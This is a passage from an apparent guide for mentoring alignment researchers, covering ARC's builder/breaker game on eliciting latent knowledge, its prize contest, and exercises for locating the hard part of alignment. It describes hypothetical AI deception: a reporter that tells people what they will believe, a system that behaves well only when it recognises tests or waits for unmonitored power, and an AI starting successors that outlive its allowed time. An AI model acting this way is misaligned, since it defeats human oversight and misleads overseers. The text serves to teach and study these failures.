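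Better labels no longer seem to be enough, so the builder looks for a difference in how the two reporters work. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, whereas the translator needs only a sort of dictionary, so the builder penalises complexity. If the model of human thinking takes a million lines of code and the dictionary takes ten thousand, the penalty favours the translator. To defeat this proposal, the breaker only has to imagine a bigger predictor, perhaps one that tracks individual atoms, whose dictionary takes ten million lines, so that the penalty favours the simulator.

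The builder also notices that the simulator needs the finished footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can look up the diamond's position earlier. The builder therefore proposes penalizing reporters for relying on late results. The breaker responds with a thief who rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute what the owner will believe, but not yet where the diamond will be. A reporter that answers at that point to avoid the penalty will say the diamond is safe.

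Christiano and colleagues play several more rounds, and the breaker defeats every strategy, though some of the later wins are narrow. One proposal compares the reporter's answers across many situations to catch inconsistencies, and they call their own argument against it "very far from watertight".

### Why nobody has to run anything

These rounds need no experiment because the builder claims that a method would work whatever neural networks learn, and a single possible case refutes that claim. The players can therefore ignore how likely the case is, and neither has to believe that real predictors use Bayesian networks. Christiano explained the aim in *My research methodology*, also from 2021. Most methods for preventing an AI system from deceiving people depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, and he wanted one that would work however those facts turned out.

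The breaker's counterexample must still describe a system that understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. The diamond example suits this standard because people rarely argue about whether a diamond is in a room. A builder who doubts the counterexample can demand more detail and look for a contradiction in it. Either player must be able to make an idea more precise when asked. If they can't, ARC treats the idea as a failure it can learn from.

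Such rules would have helped the student who was trying to define "goal", because he could not tell whether the ant colony counted against his definition. In the vault example, a builder who hears about the rigged camera can see without help that the penalty on late results has failed.

Christiano and colleagues agree with critics that alignment theory often lacks good feedback, but think this game supplies enough for real progress, partly because they can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Their claim about rejection seems right, but a strategy that survives has only been tested by the breakers who happened to try. They also say they very rarely make a strategy or counterexample fully precise before they feel they know who will win. Researchers with years of practice may be able to trust that feeling, but a beginner will often have to write down the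 details.

### 197 proposals

In early 2022, *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described. An entrant could win without solving ELK by forcing ARC to come up with a new counterexample.

The contest was partly a way of teaching. ARC wanted people to "get into ARC's headspace" and invited questions, even dumb ones. It promised to try to answer rough outlines with a short verdict, for example that an idea might qualify if it were clearer. It also listed what made its known counterexamples work and described the breaker's most general strategy, which is to suppose that the system learns to pursue exactly what the training rewards.

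The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, or about one for every six proposals, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. No proposal won the largest prize on offer.

One winning proposal relied on continuity, penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To defeat the proposal, ARC had to suppose that the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences,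 where adding "not" hardly alters the text but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

Another group of proposals rewarded reporters for giving varied answers, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a simulator can earn that reward by varying its answers at random. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these proposals got only honourable mentions.

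The contest is good evidence that strangers can learn the rules from a document and make moves that the experts have to think about. It is weaker evidence that the judging was reliable, because ARC both wrote the counterexamples and picked the winners, and it admitted to many fuzzy judgment calls and to "slightly inconsistent standards" between the first and second halves of the contest. In one case, the counterexample to some proposals had the same structure as a published one without technically being the same, and ARC found it a little ambiguous whether that counted as new. A mentor who plays the game at a whiteboard will also have to decide what counts as a new counterexample.

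ARC also underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and had already considered most of the approaches. The problem may have only a few natural approaches, or the proposals may have converged because the entrants all worked from the same long document, which pointed them toward certain approaches. The contest could not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not measure how much the entrants learned.

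### What became of the programme

When the ELK report came out, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution existed, and a 25 per cent chance of progress within a year that would change the overall outlook. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, applied a different idea to the report's example of a diamond in a vault. If researchers understood why the predictor normally predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, they might notice when it makes that prediction for some other reason, such as the camera being rigged.

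In June 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had managed to turn this idea into a well-defined conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner". ARC now mainly tries to estimate how a neural network behaves by analysing its weights, without assuming that untested inputs will resemble tested ones. One of its algorithms estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Anyone can check such an estimate by running the network enough times, so ARC's programme, which began with arguments about imaginary vaults, has moved towards questions that a computer can help settle.

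Christiano left ARC to work for the US government and returned to lead it in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and says that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

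The game quickly eliminated many ideas, including many that clever people would otherwise have spent months on. It did not lead to a solution, and a mentor shouldn't promise a student that it will.

### Playing as partners

Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, proposed a more cooperative version in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* in 2022. Both players aim to map out the possible proposals. The builder guards against rejecting a good plan, and the breaker guards against accepting a bad one.

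Demski thinks a helpful breaker should look for counterexamples that "strike at the heart of a proposal" and rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator is one such counterexample, because it threatens almost any method that trains a system on people's judgments. Early in the game, the plans and the objections are both informal. If the breaker can raise only a fiddly technical point, that usually suggests the plan makes sense and now needs more detail, though Demski allows that the breaker may also sense a deeper fault without being able to identify it. When a vague word such as "values" keeps preventing the players from judging a plan, they have found a concept that needs deconfusion.

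Demski also lets the builder make claims about probability. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten coins, that happens once in 1,024 tries, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, it is too unlikely to worry about. The builder has to state the assumption that makes the bad case unlikely, and the breaker can then attack it, for example by asking whether the same person made all the coins.

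Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems came up earlier, objected in the comments that the game encourages people to take one speculative danger after another as given, until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the actual problem. In Turner's example, developers take a network that has learned only by prediction and imitation, and reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker says the network may come to care about the reward signal instead. Turner conjectured that such a network would not yet have a detailed picture of its own training, so the early rewards would teach it to care about diamonds. Whether this happens depends on details that researchers can study now. But players often conclude that simple reinforcement learning won't work, instead of asking which training settings would make the danger real.

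Demski replied that the builder can make exactly that argument, or test the assumption the breaker exposed. A counterexample lowers the players' estimate of a proposal, but they can return to the proposal if the alternatives look worse. Demski suspected that when people treat counterexamples as final, the problem is how they play rather than the game itself. Turner mostly accepted this, and said the criticism applied to the game as Turner remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about how much people can learn about far more capable systems from experiments on today's networks. Demski doubted they can learn much, and compared such experiments to guessing at the landscape beyond the next hill. Turner expected the experiments to reduce the uncertainty a good deal.

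Turner's concession matters less to a mentor than it might seem, because students learn the game as people actually play it. The objection is also stronger against ARC's original rules, which don't let the builder reply that a danger is unlikely. No experiment on present systems can therefore rescue a proposal under those rules, though one can under Demski's. A student who may go on to do practical work is probably better off learning Demski's version. For each rejected proposal, the student should write down the assumption the counterexample depended on and whether anyone could test it.

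### With a beginner

Suppose a student proposes that a company should release an AI system only after it has behaved well in 10,000 tests. Her mentor could object that none of the tests is in Portuguese. She would add some, the mentor would object that none is in Welsh, and they could continue like this for the rest of the programme.

A more useful breaker asks about a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. This counterexample defeats any number of tests, in any language, as long as the system can tell that they are tests. It also shows the student that she could try to make tests the system can't recognise, or look for evidence other than its behaviour.

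Then they swap roles. The mentor defends a plan to hide the tests among ordinary requests, and the student has to break it. After a while she suggests a system that waits for an opportunity no tester would dare to create, such as real control of a power grid. Breaking is a gentler place to start because she could find this flaw without a plan of her own. She will find building harder because it requires her to state her assumptions. Students need practice in both roles, since one who only breaks proposals may become very good at explaining why nothing works, while one who only builds them will keep waiting for the mentor to find the flaw.

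The mentor should also sometimes defend a plan that he believes in. If the student finds a counterexample, she learns that the same rules apply to his proposals as to hers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* alternates between strategies and counterexamples, which gives a student some practice that depends less on her mentor. He can show her a strategy from the report and have her write a counterexample before she reads the published one. Hers may differ and still work, so they will have to argue about whether it does, but they can use ARC's three conditions. After a dozen rounds, she may notice that the same few objections recur.

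### Language models as breakers

A student no longer has to wait for the weekly meeting to hear an objection, because a language model can produce twenty in a minute. Researchers have begun to measure whether these objections are any good.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on philosophy, AI safety and other subjects, all rated by hand. The ratings include centrality (how much the text depends on the point under attack), strength (how well the attack succeeds) and correctness (whether the critique's claims are true). One of the texts makes a case for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, and a critique of it objects that approval voting still forces voters to think strategically. Four raters gave this critique nearly full marks for correctness, but half marks or less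 for centrality and about 0.3 out of 1 overall. They judged the objection largely true but not very damaging, which is the distinction Demski wants breakers to make.

Models can badly misjudge whether a critique succeeds. One text in the collection contains a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong because someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can still agree that she believes in one. The "ought" comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full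 marks for correctness. A student who relied on Opus 4's scores would have rejected the argument for the wrong reason and missed its actual flaw.

Newer models do better. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 1,461 arguments about 560 texts and combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. In August 2026 the best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. They put the practical ceiling at about 91 because the experts' ratings are noisy. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on judging arguments in about a year. The index covers how well a model judges objections that someone else has written, but a breaker also has to think of them.

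The evidence there is thinner. Cooper and colleagues noted in 2025 that the model-written critiques in their collection were disproportionately weak. But the researchers had chosen many of these critiques because models disagreed about them, so they are not a fair sample of what a student would get. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on the experts' ratings made it a better judge, mostly at recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models. The improvement remained after the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply learned to spot a style.

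In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models find counterexamples to a definition, repair it and repeat the process. People and models agreed to a significant extent about what makes a good counterexample, though trained people sometimes disagreed with one another. More rounds produced longer definitions but not necessarily better ones, much as the student's list of tests grew when her mentor kept naming languages.

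Persuasiveness is a poor guide to which objections to take seriously. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could hold a coherent debate and change people's minds, yet could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. Beginners have trouble telling a persuasive objection from a good one. For practice, a mentor can have the student ask a model for twenty objections to her proposal, cross out the false ones, and rank the rest by how many similar proposals each would defeat. The mentor then reads her ranking and asks about the objections she crossed out.

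## Learning to find the hard part of the alignment problem

A student can become good at breaking proposals and still choose a project that makes no difference to whether anyone can align an advanced AI system. Mentors often say such a student is avoiding the hard part, the obstacle that defeats most proposed solutions and that a real solution must overcome. The student who wanted to release a system after 10,000 tests ran into an obstacle like this when her mentor asked about a system that recognises tests. She could have spent months adding tests in Welsh without getting closer to overcoming it.

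### Why beginners end up on easier pieces

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth explains the drift with imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the vault and the camera. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has results, but it is very hard to measure whether they will help align a powerful system, so over time the field fills with people like him.

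Wentworth thinks individuals also flinch from hard problems. Carol notices that a thief who tampers with the sensors would destroy the feedback she planned to train on, and she briefly wonders how to manage without accurate sensors. She sees nowhere to start, so within seconds she returns to an easier question and finds a justification afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. According to Wentworth, people in Raemon's workshops on *Baba Is You* very reliably did something similar, calling a level impossible without some convenient assumption. They were wrong, because every level of the game has a solution, but Carol can't be sure that her problem can be solved without such an assumption.

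Wentworth acknowledges that the story of Alice and Bob would go the same way if Bob's problem were the right one to work on. The story is a reason to distrust visible progress as a sign of importance, but not a reason to think Bob's work is unimportant.

### Three strategies and one obstacle

Wentworth's main exercise for finding the hard part is the alignment game tree, which is builder/breaker played on many proposals at once. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes a version in which two or three people share a document. One lists as many proposals as possible, the others write objections underneath, the first adds patches under the objections, and so on. When the document becomes unmanageable, they look for failures that appear in many branches.

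The strategies below are adapted from *Alignment Game Tree*, a document that some of the participants wrote.

| Strategy | First failure | Patch | What defeats the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an AI system work for only five minutes | It starts another system that carries on afterwards | Train it to care only about finishing the task within five minutes | Nobody can tell whether it cares about that or about something that looked the same in training |
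| Have one model learn human values, and use its scores to train a more powerful model | The powerful model finds outcomes that score well but that people would hate | Have people correct the scores | People can't correct scores for outcomes they don't understand |
| Look inside trained networks and discard any with bad goals | People may not be able to interpret the goals | Label the network's internal states by comparing them with familiar situations | The labels may stop fitting in unfamiliar situations |

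The first failures have little in common, and a student who stopped there would think she had three separate problems. The entries in the last column look more alike. She might first summarise them as "we can't check what the system is doing", which is too broad to suggest what to work on, so she asks what exactly people can't check in each case. They can't check whether something in the system matches their idea of finishing on time, whether the scores match what they value, or whether an internal state matches its label. In each case, people have a concept and the system has its own way of representing the world. The two agree wherever people can compare them, but the plan works only if they also agree where people can't.

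Researchers call this problem ontology identification. The human simulator in the vault example exploits the same gap.

She can test her statement of the obstacle by looking for a strategy that avoids it. Suppose people use an AI system only to write proofs, which Lean checks. They can then tell that a proof is valid without knowing what the system means by anything. The obstacle therefore affects only plans that rely on the system to represent something people care about. A breaker could reply that the system might tamper with the computer running Lean, in which case people would again need to know what it was trying to do.

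In summer 2022, about 15 people wrote an alignment game tree as a nested list, and many complained that it was unmanageable. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth suggests using dedicated critics or sticky notes on a wall. Jeremy Gillen's *Technical alignment game tree draft* is easier to read because it groups strategies by the kind of AI system they assume. Its branches on supervising a system as it grows more capable and on redirecting a network's internal search are far apart, but both depend on seeing clearly inside the network.

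Wentworth hopes the exercise will save newcomers years of work on dead ends. He reports that he, Christiano and Garrabrant all reached ontology identification by very different paths, and that Christiano got there within months of adopting builder/breaker, after years on other approaches. This is weak evidence, since it comes from someone who already believes that ontology identification is the right problem. The participants' own trees would not be independent evidence either. Before the second session, Wentworth suggested that they read Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect failure and his own essays on why popular strategies won't work, so they may have got the hard part Wentworth had identified from the reading. A mentor could avoid this by giving students neutral descriptions of the proposals first and the criticisms afterwards. Rohan also recommended having descriptions on hand while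 working.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Another exercise removes the limits on computing power. Students imagine a "hypercomputer" on a USB stick that returns any program's output within microseconds, however many steps the program takes. They then try to write a program for it, such as one that takes instructions in English, works out what the user means and does it. They can leave parts unwritten, but should work out each part's inputs and outputs.

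In 2015, MIRI described a similar method of choosing research problems, which was to ask what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of filling the universe with diamond, meaning carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The computer's program has to build a model of the world, predict the result of each plan, and choose the plan that leads to the most diamond.

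Brute force seems to provide the model. The computer tries every possible program, up to some length, as an explanation of its sensor data, discards those that got anything wrong, and gives more weight to simpler ones. If the goal were a high score in a game, this would be enough, because the remaining programs predict the score, provided the computer couldn't change the score by tampering with the game. But no sensor reports the amount of diamond in the universe. The student needs a function that finds carbon atoms inside a program that was kept only because its predictions were right, and nothing in that program need be labelled "atom". The function must also keep working when the computer discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and rebuilds its model. This is the problem of ontology identification again. She can't write the function, and a faster computer won't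 help because she doesn't know what the function should do.

MIRI uses chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no calculating machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. No program beat the world champion for more than four decades after that, but someone with only Poe's understanding could not have started writing one.

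One reader objected that if a problem still looks impossible with unlimited computing power, the simplification may be making it harder. This worry is reasonable for the diamond example, because a network trained on human writing may represent carbon atoms in a far more convenient form than a program found by brute force. After the exercise, a mentor should ask whether the gap would remain in a system someone might actually build.

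Rohan had little sense of what a hypercomputer could help with, so had no concrete idea how to begin any of the programs and never reached the obstacles that the exercise is meant to reveal. Rohan struggled to invent new measuring tools for alignment for a similar reason, and would have liked more examples from the history of science first. A mentor could work through the diamond program with a student before setting another, but that would only partly fix the problem. By 2024, after trying to train people himself, Wentworth had concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study, because people without it can't see where to start on the hard problems.

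### What are the important problems?

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he would ask which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs working on something unimportant. *Research Hamming Questions* turns this into a timed written exercise. Students also imagine that their field has achieved perfect understanding and list the main barriers to reaching that point, then guess how people with good judgment would answer. The next day, Rohan struggled to turn the answers into a plan because he was unsure how to divide his time between learning and research.

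In his talk *You and Your Research*, Hamming said that a problem is important only if one has a "reasonable attack" on it. Wentworth's test in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* is almost the reverse, since he thinks a problem that seems pretty solvable is probably not a hard part. A student can satisfy both by finding a small case that keeps the difficulty. For example, she could simulate a world of a few hundred cells, train a network to predict it, and try to find the "atoms" in the network without using what she knows about how she built the world.

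### Choosing a project

Wentworth's principles come from his answers to people who asked what he thought of their projects. He considers it most important to tackle the hard parts. He says people commonly avoid them by planning to hand them to a future AI system, arguing that there is no time to solve them, or recruiting others in the hope that those people will solve them. He objects that when a workaround fails, nobody is closer to solving the hard part. He thinks this is why alignment research so rarely builds on earlier alignment research.

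He also wants researchers to look inside AI systems, because behaviour alone provides much less information and, in his experience, people who study only behaviour are usually avoiding something hard. They shouldn't decide in advance where in a network a concept must be. Someone who examines only the connections between units may miss a concept that is spread across many of them. He suggests changing one thing in the environment and seeing what changes in the trained network.

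A project also needs an intuitive story about what it is looking for, or the researcher will end up cataloguing patterns. In Wentworth's example, a network of loosely connected modules should tolerate many parameter changes, because each module can change internally without affecting the others. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the same reasoning applies to a network that is one big module. Wentworth replied that he wasn't entirely convinced by the argument either, though he thinks a story can give a project direction even if it is wrong.

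Adam Shimi asked what happens if the hard part is impossible. He suggested trying to prove that it is, since impossibility proofs in theoretical computer science often show how to reframe a problem. Wentworth thinks a problem can be worth attempting even if one will probably not solve it. He recommends practising on famous hard problems with the aim of solving them outright, and once spent at least a month looking for a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n² steps. He thinks such attempts build useful habits, such as guessing the result before starting a long calculation.

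Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on the problem for about a decade, gives similar advice in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He offers no evidence for it and says he doesn't know whether his mentoring succeeded. He wants beginners to break proposals five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and to choose complete plans for a safe and useful AI system over components. A complete plan shows which part still contains the difficulty. The five-minute strategy, for example, needs a timer, which is easy to build, and a rule against starting successors, which sounds simple but requires someone to define "successor".

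When a proposal fails, he advises drawing a very general conclusion, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then attacking that conclusion. He expects many of these conclusions to be wrong, but thinks a bold hypothesis gives students something to test. The student with the three strategies did this when she thought of the system that only writes proofs.

Benson-Tilsen also tells students to assume that they already rely on other people's answers to questions that steer their research, and to find and doubt those answers. He says people often work for years on an assumption they never examined, and by then find it hard to change course. But he warns that a student who asks "alignment to what?" may just be questioning the easiest assumption, and so miss what an experienced researcher is trying to explain.

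He advises mentors to give very motivated students firm but abstract guidance, the way a climbing coach might suggest trying a wider variety of moves without saying where to put a foot. This leaves students room to think in ways the mentor doesn't. Such guidance would probably have suited Rohan badly in the hypercomputer exercise, and Wentworth came to regret giving his apprentice so much freedom. Abstract advice makes more sense for someone who already has several things to try.

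### Soares and Christiano

This assumes the mentor knows what the hard part is, and experienced researchers disagree about that. In 2022 Soares reviewed a range of research plans and argued that most of them miss the hard part. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will quickly extend to situations far from its training, while its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but once people became capable enough, they invented birth control.

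Soares made two objections to eliciting latent knowledge. A system might gain new abilities outside training, as humans gained much of theirs through culture, so further training might not correct it quickly enough. A reporter that could read the system's thoughts might also fail once the system invented new concepts, as brain-imaging tools developed on other mammals might fail on a person thinking about abstract mathematics.

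Christiano replied that this was too vague to help. He wanted Soares to describe what such a system would be computing and why the reporter would stop working. He had considered several ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for better plans internally or improving how it thinks. Some raised real problems, but none looked fatal to him. He thought Soares's sense of the hard part had not been tested much against reality or formal reasoning, and he preferred to work on the hardest difficulty he could describe concretely, even if other difficulties would follow. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

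Wentworth objected that Christiano's method assumes that stating the problem faithfully and concretely isn't the hard part. Researchers often notice similar bottlenecks before they can describe them precisely, and he thought they shouldn't ignore that evidence. Christiano answered that he would agree if people had watched many plausible approaches fail and then introduced the sharp left turn to explain what the failures had in common. But he thought existing approaches failed for more basic reasons, so there was no such pattern to explain.

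Christiano's answer seems right about the game tree. The student found ontology identification by comparing failures, and anyone can check her table. She would be unlikely to find the sharp left turn that way, because the case for it depends on a general argument about how minds gain abilities. That argument may be correct, but a student has to assess it separately, which few people find easy. Christiano had been around MIRI for a long time and still could not tell exactly what Soares had in mind. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had criticised, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent.

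### Working where progress is visible

Wentworth's 2024 essay compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, although he lost them in the park. The essay assumes that most researchers are doing this and refers doubters to earlier criticisms by Wentworth and Soares. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on. Another found the essay's account of flinching insightful, but thought that researchers with well-developed taste can also do great work by following their curiosity. *What just happened?* makes the harsher charge that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the leading companies advance AI capabilities.

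One critic argued, more practically, that students should learn the theoretical objections and then test the ideas on real models anyway. The objections to eliciting latent knowledge and debate show that a method could fail in some possible case, but not that a mixture of imperfect methods would fail on the systems people will build first. Akbir Khan and colleagues, for example, found in 2024 that debate between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. The critic thought Alice was the one who flinched, because she gave up at the first apparent obstacle.

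Each side can therefore accuse the other's students of avoiding the hard part of the problem. An experiment like Khan's can show that a theoretical worry does not arise in present models, but not what would happen on questions where nobody knows the right answer, which is where the student's three strategies failed.

### "You are avoiding the hard part"

Suppose a student wants to spend ten weeks measuring whether language models describe their goals consistently when people reword the question, and her mentor tells her that she is avoiding the hard part. She should ask him which obstacle he means and where exactly it would make her project fail.

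He might answer that a model that has learned what people like to hear could give the same false answer however a question is worded. This is good feedback whatever she thinks of his other opinions, because she can check it herself and it would also defeat many similar projects. Or he might answer that nothing she measures will survive the sharp left turn. He may be right, but she now knows that people who have thought about that claim for years reject it, so she should treat it as his opinion and ask him for the argument and the name of someone who disagrees.

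She can also use the standard Soares applied to other people's plans. He gave credit to some he expected to fail, including Wentworth's, because they would solve a large part of the problem if they succeeded. She can imagine that her project works perfectly and ask whether the obstacle would be any smaller. If she can't explain how, her mentor's complaint is probably fair. The simulated world of a few hundred cells would pass this test, but only if she doesn't tell her method where the atoms are.

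She can also ask a researcher from a different background what the hard part is, before mentioning her mentor's answer. If the researcher and her mentor name the same obstacle, that is some evidence that it is the hard part, though weaker evidence if both have read the same essays. If they name different obstacles, she could look for a project that would help with both. Finally, she should look back at her notes from the week she chose her topic. If she wrote down a harder question and dropped it within minutes without giving a reason, she may have done what Carol did.

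## Deriving predictions about real machine learning systems

A student can prove a theorem about a hard problem and still not know whether the theorem applies to any trained AI system. Her mentor can find out early by requiring her to state what the theory predicts about a trained model and then test that prediction.

The student who started from Wentworth's party proved that making an unlikely outcome likely takes many helpful actions, provided no single action can multiply the outcome's probability by more than some number c. Suppose her mentor asks what this implies about a small network trained to get out of a maze. The network can move in four directions and has a time limit.

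She starts by checking her assumption. Random moves reach the exit in one game in 1,000. She samples a few dozen positions, finds no move that more than doubles the chance of getting out, and takes c to be 2. She then decides to measure how often the network gets out when it chooses only five moves in each game and the rest are random. If she is right, the answer is at most 2⁵/1,000, or 3.2 per cent, and she writes down that anything clearly higher will count against her claim. For a quick test, she picks a maze small enough that her laptop can play thousands of games in an afternoon.

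Suppose the network gets out in 12 per cent of games. Her proof has no mistake, so she looks for the moves that helped most. She finds them in positions where the network is one step from the exit with one move left. Only one of the four directions wins, so choosing it multiplies the chance of getting out by four. Her sample had missed those positions. With c = 4, her limit becomes 1,024/1,000, which is more than 100 per cent, so her theorem is true but puts no useful limit on how often the network gets out of this maze in five moves.

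### Practice with quick answers

Wentworth's workshops include several exercises in connecting a theory to the world. The easiest uses existing evidence. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes a version in which students pick an alignment strategy, find its closest real-world analogy and ask what the analogy shows. Wentworth compares debate between AI systems to a jury trial. Juries are far from perfect at reaching the truth, which he considers a pretty bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first, and found that some proposals had no good analogy. The analogy's assumptions also need checking, because developers could train AI debaters on thousands of questions with known answers, which courts don't do with lawyers.

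In the fast-experiment exercise, groups take an argument and invent quick ways to probe it. Wentworth admits in *MATS Models* that the exercise relied heavily on his own comments about whether an idea was a way of looking at a system or only answered one question. A mentor who is less able to judge this may get more from another of his exercises, in which pairs estimate how long each part of a program will take to run, assuming a billion steps a second, and then run it.

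In the ball-and-cup exercise, students try to get the ball into the cup in as few tries as possible, ideally one. Suppose the ball drops 25 centimetres along the track, leaves the table horizontally and falls one metre to the floor. A student who remembers that falling turns height into speed will put the cup 2 × √(0.25 × 1) = 1 metre away. But a solid ball that rolls puts two sevenths of its energy into spinning, so it lands at about 85 centimetres. After missing by 15 centimetres, the student will look for something they left out rather than conclude that Newton was wrong. Alignment theories haven't earned that kind of trust, so when a prediction fails, it is much harder to tell whether the theory is wrong or the student left something out.

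### Three people on a team

Few people are good at both proving theorems and running experiments, so in summer 2022 Wentworth put his MATS participants in teams of three. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who both wrote up the work and facilitated, since Wentworth thinks writing and facilitating need the same skill.

Wentworth borrowed one argument for the arrangement from Jason Crawford's history of the transistor. Researchers noticed that semiconductors behaved oddly, came up with a theory to explain it and built a device from the theory. When the device didn't work quite as they expected, they went back to the theory, and they repeated this several times. Wentworth chose three members because, in his experience, somebody in a larger group usually ends up just watching. The roles are loose, and each member has to make sure their part gets done without necessarily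 doing it themselves. He finds experimentalists the easiest to recruit, because their experience shows on a CV, and theorists the hardest to recognise, especially as many of them explain things badly.

Wentworth gives reasons for this design but doesn't compare it with other kinds of team. In the research below, though, theorists and experimenters made more progress together than they had separately.

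### A fractal in a transformer

Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used it to predict a shape inside a neural network before they looked for it.

They begin with a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who knows the machine but starts reading in the middle has to work out where in the cycle it is. If the first digit she sees is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so she gives those positions probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, and she is certain of the position. Her probabilities at any moment are her belief state.

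Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit and still differ. A reader who has seen nothing and a reader who has seen "10" both think the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the reader who had seen "10" knows that a 1 must follow, while the other reader gives 1 only a 2/3 chance. A good predictor must therefore keep track of differences between belief states even when they don't affect its prediction of the next digit.

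The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the new state's most likely letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. A reader starts by believing each state is equally likely. After an A, her beliefs in the states that mostly print A, B and C are 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. If a B follows, they become about 36, 59 and 5 per cent.

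Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Reading a letter moves every point by a fixed rule, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner. The three letters produce three copies, the next letter puts copies inside those copies, and the result is a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, would contain this fractal in its internal activations if it learned to predict Mess3 well. They picked Mess3 because nobody would expect such an intricate shape to appear by accident.

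The doubtful assumption was that computational mechanics applied to transformers. The theorem behind it concerns networks that carry a memory forward from step to step, which transformers don't do. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), a podcast interview, both men recall rejecting the idea for this reason when a colleague, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, suggested it. Riechers, a physicist with a doctorate in the subject, tried to explain to Gietelink Oldenziel why it wouldn't be useful and changed his own mind while arguing. Shai, a former neuroscientist, had wanted to use the theory for years but hadn't found a way.

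The test required few resources. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter and recorded the 64 numbers in its final internal state after each possible input. They then used linear regression to map those numbers to the three probabilities a perfect reader would hold. When they plotted the results, they saw the fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern in anything, so the researchers checked whether the fractal was an artefact of the fitting. It was missing early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved. A formula fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief went with which input and refitted the formula, it placed every point in the middle of the triangle.

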